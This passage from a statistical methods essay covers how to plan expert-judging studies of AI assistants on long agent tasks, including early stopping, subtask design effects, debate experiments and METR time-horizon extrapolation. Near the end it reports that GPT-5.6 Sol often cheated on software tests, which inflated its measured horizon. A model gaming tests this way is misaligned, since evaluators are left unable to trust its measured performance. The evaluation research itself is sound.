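| True share of discordant pairs that favor the assistant | Wald's test announces a benefit | Fixed study announces a benefit | Average number of discordant pairs in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
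| 50% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 7.6 |
| 67% | 42% | 41% | 13.0 |
| 80% | 86% | 87% | 11.4 |

Wald's test therefore needs on average 37% fewer discordant pairs than the fixed study if the assistant is as good as hoped, and 58% fewer if it is useless. With 30% of episodes discordant, the fixed study takes 60 episodes, while Wald's test takes an average of 38 if the assistant is as good as hoped. At the earlier prices, running 22 fewer episodes saves about $16,500 in judgments and reference verdicts.

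Some studies that can stop early run longer than the fixed-size study. Even if 80% of discordant pairs favor the assistant, 12% of studies are still undecided after 18 such pairs. To set a budget, researchers need a maximum study size, and stopping there without a conclusion reduces power somewhat. The panel also has to settle each discordant pair as it arrives, because researchers can't update the ratio until they know which verdict was right.

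*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test, with a maximum number of trials, for comparing robot control programs. The problem resembles expert grading because a person has to reset the scene between trials, and studies typically have only 10 to 60 trials. The stopping rule is calculated directly for pass/fail data and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The test saved many trials when the difference between programs was large. Two versions of a towel-folding program succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and the test would have stopped after 19 trials each. It saved none when two programs that put a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% and 76% of the time, because 100 trials each weren't enough for a decision.

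### Looking at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each new observation. In a 95% sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. Researchers can therefore check the results whenever they like, stop for any reason, or add episodes after a disappointing result without losing that guarantee. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) built such sequences for many kinds of data in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*.

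The price is a wider interval. For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, one standard version is

$$\bar{x}_n \pm \sigma\sqrt{\frac{n\rho^2+1}{n^2\rho^2}\left[\ln(n\rho^2+1) + 2\ln\frac{1}{0.05}\right]}.$$

The researchers choose $\rho$ before the study, and that choice determines the sample size $n$ at which the confidence sequence is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. This happens when $n\rho^2$ is about 8, where the sequence's half-width is 3.0 standard errors and the ordinary interval's is 1.96. In the 57-episode study, the margin would be about ±20 points instead of ±13. Matching the ordinary interval would take 2.4 times as many episodes.

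*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest application to human grading. An AI model grades every item, its grades help decide which items people should check, and inverse-probability weights correct for the uneven selection. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the best earlier method needed about 1,100. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 labels if researchers look only once. At $259 each, 870 expert judgments would cost about $225,000.

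A study with a dozen experts and a fixed budget rarely needs a statistical method that stays valid however long the study runs. Snyder and colleagues found that such a method detected 10-point differences much less often than methods with a fixed maximum sample size. A few planned looks at the data, or Wald's test with a cap on sample size, make better use of expert hours.

### What long episodes change

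When a study meets its stopping rule, some judgments are usually still under way. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that stopped for benefit after 174 results, when 221 patients had already joined. Including all 221 changed the odds ratio only from 2.24 to 2.28. Late results can change a small study more. Suppose Wald's test stops after six favorable pairs in a row, and a seventh pair that was still being judged turns out unfavorable. The likelihood ratio falls from 16.8 to 6.7, well below the 16 needed to stop. Researchers should decide beforehand that the test is settled when the ratio first reaches the threshold, as the 5% error rate assumes, and that the final estimate will include every finished pair.

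The order of judging also affects how much early stopping can save. If the same judge grades an episode twice, a month apart, most of the first verdicts may be in before any episode has its second. Stopping halfway through the second round of a 58-episode study saves 29 of 116 judgments, or 25% instead of the 50% researchers might expect. Researchers can avoid the wait by having different judges give the two verdicts, or by finishing one batch of episodes before starting the next.

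Stopping early can overstate an assistant's benefit if judges learn during the study. Suppose the assistant adds 30 points in the first of five batches and 25, 20, 15 and 10 in the later ones, because judges gradually learn to spot typical mistakes without it. The average benefit is 20 points, but a study that stops after two batches would report 27.5, even with no random error. Balancing the order of the conditions doesn't help, because the benefit is changing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a stopping tool for AI evaluations that requires the observations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and recommends shuffling the items. Shuffling episodes doesn't remove the effect of judges' growing experience. Practice episodes before the study help, as does having each judge grade a minimum number of episodes before researchers first check the results.

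An agent may also become outdated during a study that lasts months. If researchers switch to a newer agent halfway, the two halves may measure different effects, and the combined result describes neither agent. Running the agent on all 58 tasks costs only about $1,700, so it is better to do this at the start and have experts judge the episodes in random order. Stopping early then doesn't save the cost of the runs, but it gives a result while people still use the agent.

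An early look is pointless if the first batch is very small. If all discordant pairs favor the assistant, McNemar's $z$ is the square root of their number. Reaching O'Brien and Fleming's first threshold of 4.56 would therefore take 21 discordant pairs, but the first batch has only 12 episodes. Pocock's threshold takes six discordant pairs by this approximation and seven by the exact test. If 30% of episodes are discordant, seven such pairs would take about 23 episodes. The software experiments with large reported savings start with far more data. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) used Pocock's method to compare AI models, with a first look after 600 automatically scored examples. For 58 expert-judged episodes, one look at the halfway point is probably enough.

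If three judges produce most of the early pairs, one judge's preference for the assistant can trigger any of these stopping rules. Every judge should therefore contribute to every batch, and the test statistic should include the variation between judges, as it does in radiology reader studies.

### Why the estimate is too high after an early stop

A study is more likely to stop early for benefit when chance has inflated its result, so estimates from studies that stop this way are too high on average. Small studies exaggerate effects for the same reason, but early stopping exaggerates them more because the threshold is stricter and the sample smaller. In Wald's test, if 80% of discordant pairs truly favor the assistant, the observed share averages 88% in studies that stop for benefit and 33% in studies that stop for lack of benefit.

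Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million medical trials with one interim look. In those that stopped for benefit, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the observed one. The typical overestimate was 14.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points when the same trials ran to completion and reached significance. Stricter thresholds barely reduced the overestimate. It depended mainly on the number of events, such as heart attacks, that a trial had recorded, and about 250 events kept it below 5 points.

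If the paired study has 58 episodes and one O'Brien–Fleming look after 29, the threshold at that look is 2.80 standard errors. The standard error at that point is 9.5 points, so the study stops early only if the observed gain is at least 26.5 points. If the true gain is 20 points, about a quarter of such studies stop early, and the average observed gain among them is 32 points.

Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, describe several corrections. One subtracts the average bias over all studies with the same design, whether or not they stop early:

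$$\text{bias}(\theta) = \frac{I_2 - I_1}{I_2\sqrt{I_1}}\;\phi\!\left(e - \theta\sqrt{I_1}\right).$$

$I_1$ and $I_2$ are one divided by the squared standard error at the interim look and at the planned end, $e$ is the early threshold, $\phi$ is the normal density and $\theta$ is the true effect. Since $\theta$ is unknown, researchers look for the value that equals the observed effect minus the bias calculated at that value. For a study that stopped with an observed gain of 30 points, the corrected estimate is 28.

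Another approach corrects for the bias among only those studies that stopped early. It reduces the same 30 points to about 7, because a lucky study of a weak assistant would also land barely above the threshold. This estimate is very sensitive to the observed gain, and a gain of 35 points would give an estimate of 29 points. Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer conditional estimates but note that statisticians haven't agreed. I would report both, along with an interval that uses the stopping threshold instead of 1.96. Here that interval runs from 4 to 56 points, which fairly reflects the uncertainty left after 29 episodes.

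Few researchers correct for the upward bias that stopping early introduces. Robertson and colleagues cite a review in which 46 of 68 group-sequential trials had stopped early, and only three of the 46 disclosed a correction. Leaving out the studies that stopped early when combining results creates a downward bias instead. In the 58-episode example, the studies that continue to the end report 18 points on average, because those with the luckiest early results have already stopped.

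## Are a few long episodes better than many short subtasks?

Early stopping might save a third of the judgments in a study of long episodes, but shorter tasks save far more time. In the earlier budget, an expert needs 2.16 hours to judge an eight-hour task. In that time, the expert could judge about a dozen claims at 11 minutes each. The study would then measure how well people judge short claims, which may be weak evidence of how well they judge eight-hour tasks.

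### What hundreds of short judgments can show

Experiments on AI debate show how much data short tasks can provide. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, drawn from a pool of 121. The 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions took about 11 minutes each, or about 164 hours in total. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy (p < 0.01). In the same time, experts could have judged 76 eight-hour episodes, or 38 per condition, and the smallest detectable difference would have been 32 percentage points.

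Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among skeptical ones. The difference between those advantages is 10.5 points with a standard error of about 6.3, so even with 896 sessions, the study doesn't establish that debate helps one group more.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each of 507 people a single session. The study crossed five conditions with two starting beliefs, right or wrong, about a topic such as supersonic aircraft. A power analysis had called for at least 200 people. Among the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after seeing a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Twenty-three of them changed their verdict, 19 from wrong to right (p = 0.028 after correction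 for multiple tests). Of the 80 judges in the consultancy condition, 34 changed their verdict, only 16 of them from wrong to right, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

A significant gain in only one condition doesn't show that the two conditions differ significantly. Accuracy after the sessions was 8.9 points higher with debate, with a 95% interval from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives debate a larger advantage, 19 points with an interval from 2 to 36, but this comparison doesn't correct for the study's other tests.

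The most precise of these experiments found no benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got AI-written suggestions on what to look up. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. The reported spread between participants implies a 95% interval for the suggestions' effect from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1, so they were close to useless for these questions. A study with a few dozen long episodes would be too imprecise to show this. The roughly 5,100 judgments cost about $89,000, which would buy about 340 judgments of eight-hour tasks.

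| Experiment | People | Judgments | Time per judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 896 | 11 min | 70.1% right after debate, 60.0% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 507 | One short session | Debate: 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy: 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 | 768 | 7 min | 71% right with the AI's help, 75% for the AI alone |
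| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 | About 5,100 | 20 min | 73% right with research suggestions, 74% without |

People can also do well on short questions by using strategies that don't work on long episodes. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. A judge can't rely on already knowing the answer when grading an agent's eight-hour data analysis, because nobody knows the result beforehand.

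Carro and colleagues chose simply structured questions with unfamiliar content over long, multi-step problems. As a result, about half of their judges started with the right belief, which let the researchers see debates mislead people as well as correct them. These questions suit a test of whether debate changes minds, but they don't require judges to trace a result through many steps.

### Why subtasks from one episode count for less

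Researchers interested in long tasks could divide each long episode into parts and collect a verdict on every part. Ten episodes with ten parts each give 100 verdicts. But verdicts on parts of the same episode tend to be right or wrong together, because the parts share a request, an agent and often the same misunderstanding.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two verdicts from the same episode and $k$ the number of parts. If one verdict has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the $k$ verdicts has variance

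$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of verdicts by it gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. With $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 3.7, so 100 subtasks from 10 episodes are as informative as about 27 independent ones. Splitting the episodes further adds little. Splitting each of the 10 episodes into 100 parts would be equivalent to having 33 independent verdicts, and no number of parts could be equivalent to more than $10/\rho$.

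If each condition has 100 such subtasks, the minimum detectable effect is 38 points, compared with 20 for 100 independent verdicts. Researchers who ignore the correlation would also underestimate the standard error by a factor of 1.9, and would find a significant difference in 31% of studies of an assistant that has no effect.

There seems to be no published value of $\rho$ for experts judging parts of agent work, but data on agents suggest that it can be high for repeated attempts at one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 0.67. METR runs each task six times, and at that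 correlation six attempts give as precise an estimate of the agent's overall success rate as 1.4 attempts at separate tasks.

METR allows for a similar problem with groups of related tasks, which it calls families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as four. The design-effect formula also reduces 16 tasks to four when $\rho = 0.2$. METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling families first, then tasks, then attempts.

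The formula also applies to several verdicts from one judge. Participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. If two verdicts by the same person correlate at 0.1, the 448 debates are equivalent to about 250 independent ones and the 448 consultancies to about 290. The 10-point difference is still significant, though by a smaller margin. Carro and colleagues avoided this correlation by taking one verdict per person, so they had to recruit about 690 people to get 507 usable responses. Taking one verdict per person isn't feasible with experts who each need four hours of paid training.

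Subtasks are still worth collecting if an expert has already spent time learning the task. The allocation formula for judges also gives the best number of subtasks per episode:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_e}{c_s}},$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of adding an episode and $c_s$ the cost of judging one more subtask. If learning the task takes 49 minutes and the agent run costs $30, then $c_e$ is about $128. With ten-minute subtasks at $20 each and $\rho = 0.3$, the formula gives four subtasks per episode. This assumes that researchers already know the right verdict on every subtask.

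### What judges can miss when they see only parts

Splitting work into parts produces more verdicts, and a judge may also be more accurate on a part than on the whole. Someone who can't say whether a financial report is sound may still be able to check that its totals add up. Bowkis and colleagues consider decomposition useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the original task. They say it is an open question how often this is true of the research tasks they worry about.

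They worry that some parts of a task stay as hard as the whole. For example, deciding whether a new AI system is safe might require judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to that system. Experts may disagree about this even when the experiment is impeccable, and a wrong judgment can invalidate the overall conclusion.

Other errors are visible only when the parts are read together. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A judge who sees only one part can miss such problems, just as the airline upgrade looked correct to anyone who hadn't read the policy.

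Grading an episode in parts can find more or fewer errors than grading it whole, depending on how many errors lie within a single part. Suppose a judge who grades the whole episode catches half of all fatal errors, while a judge who grades the parts separately catches 90% of the errors within one part and none that span several. Grading the parts finds more fatal errors only if at least 56% of them lie within a single part. Researchers could estimate that share from a few dozen failed episodes before choosing a design.

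Combining verdicts on separate parts can also cause judges to reject more sound episodes. If judges wrongly reject 5% of sound parts, and an episode passes only if all ten of its parts pass, they will reject about 40% of sound episodes. They would have to wrongly reject no more than about 1% of sound parts to keep that figure near 10%. Both calculations assume that mistakes on different parts are independent.

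Assuming independence can also make people overconfident, which is the main objection Bowkis and colleagues raise. In their example, an agent writes ten papers that each give evidence that its successor is safe. If each paper independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, all ten will mislead about once in ten million cases. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, all ten will mislead 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for combining judgments of parts don't handle such correlations.

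They also suggest using research projects that people completed after the agent's training data ended as long tasks with known outcomes. An agent could continue such a project from its early notes, and researchers could compare its conclusions with what people eventually found. That would save some of the cost of reference verdicts, though an agent may reach a different conclusion that is also correct.

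### Measuring at several lengths and extrapolating

A middle course is to measure tasks of several lengths, fit a curve and read off the value for tasks too long to study directly. METR does this for agents. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, on which it predicts that an agent will succeed half of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method and fitted the curve

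$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They found that an agent's 80% horizon was typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.86, and such an agent succeeds on 88% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and on 23% of tasks four times as long.

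Timing skilled people on the tasks is expensive. The original measurement used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. On the two sets with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR uses only the times of successful attempts. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On some of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

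Few long tasks have measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks in its current collection take eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 and has estimates for the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* counts five tasks of 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

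| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2 to 3.4 h | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0 to 8.0 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12 h | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 880 |

The first three rows date from January 2026, and a correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last two rows come from METR (2026), which found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tests. Discarding the cheating attempts left several long tasks with no data, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than a year of round-the-clock work. METR does not consider any of the figures for this model robust.

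Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and also added some shorter ones, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

Near the edge of the measured range, the time horizon estimate also depends on factors that have little to do with long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. Counting its occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes lowers the estimate to 9 hours, because the fitted curve of success rate against task length can then fall more steeply. Dropping the 15% of tasks that are public lowers it to about 7 hours. Estimates from different reasonable curves vary by a factor of about 1.5.

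Task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculated that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimates. One rough correction would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

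Critics have made similar points about the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original data took between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable.

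Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate and much of that error cancels when they compare models. Much of the error also cancels in a judging study if both conditions use the same episodes at every length. Extending the trend to much longer tasks is riskier. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and most months-long human work requires collaboration.

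### How fast the uncertainty grows in a judging study

Suppose researchers test an assistant on tasks of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, with 100 episodes per condition at each length. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error of the measured gain is 7.1 points at each length. They then fit a straight line to the gain against the logarithm of task length. With $m$ lengths, a standard error of $s$ at each, and $x_i$ as the logarithm of length $i$, the standard error of the line's prediction at $x_0$ is

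$$SE(x_0) = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

The second term grows with the distance from the average measured length. The table compares the straight line with a curve that has one more parameter.

| Task length | Standard error with a straight line | Standard error with a curve that can bend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 4 hours | 6.5 points | 7.1 points |
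| 16 hours | 11 points | 31 points |
| 40 hours | 14 points | 57 points |

Judging 26 episodes of 40 hours per condition would also give a standard error of 14 points. At a judging ratio of 0.27, those judgments would cost about $67,000, compared with $34,000 for all the shorter ones. Extrapolation therefore costs about half as much, but it works only if the gain follows a straight line. Without that assumption, the shorter tasks provide almost no information about 40-hour tasks. They can't confirm the assumption either, because a straight line and a gentle curve can look the same up to four hours and differ widely at 40.

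### Splitting a budget between short and long tasks

Researchers can get some of the benefit of short tasks without relying on a curve by spending most of the money on long episodes and a little on short ones. How much the short tasks add depends on how closely the assistant's effect on them matches its effect on long ones. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the gap between the two effects, as the researchers judge it before the study. If $V_L$ and $V_S$ are the variances of the long and short estimates, weighting each estimate by its reliability gives a combined variance of

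$$\left(\frac{1}{V_L} + \frac{1}{V_S + \tau^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

More short tasks shrink $V_S$ but never $\tau$.

Training ten experts takes $4,800 of the earlier $50,000. The remaining $45,200 can buy either eight-hour episodes at about $780 each or one-hour tasks with known answers at about $68 each. Both prices include two judgments and the agent run, and the episode price also includes a panel verdict on the 30% of episodes where the two judgments differ. The table assumes the discordance from the earlier paired example (25% and 5%) for both kinds of task and leaves out differences between judges.

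| Spent on short tasks | Short tasks | Long episodes | Standard error if $\tau$ is 5 points | If $\tau$ is 10 points | If $\tau$ is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 57 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| $5,200 | 76 | 51 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| $15,200 | 222 | 38 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| $25,200 | 368 | 25 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Everything | 660 | 0 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 20.1 |

Spending about a tenth of the budget on short tasks is the safest choice, because it helps if the effects are similar and does almost no harm if they aren't. Spending a third is worthwhile only if $\tau$ is around 5 points, which is optimistic. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the same chat assistant added 18 points on one kind of question and 28 on another, even though both kinds were short.

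With the $5,200 split, the 51 long episodes cost about $26,400 for judgments, $11,900 for panel verdicts and $1,500 for agent runs. The combined estimate depends on a guess about $\tau$, so researchers should choose that guess in advance and report the result from the long episodes separately.

Running the short tasks first makes sense because they give the experts practice and can expose a bad assistant before the researchers spend $40,000 on long episodes. If the assistant adds 20 points on one-hour tasks, the chance of seeing no overall gain across 76 of them is less than one in a thousand. A result of zero or less is therefore a good reason to fix the assistant before running the long episodes, unless the researchers expect it to help only with work that is too long for a judge to hold in mind.
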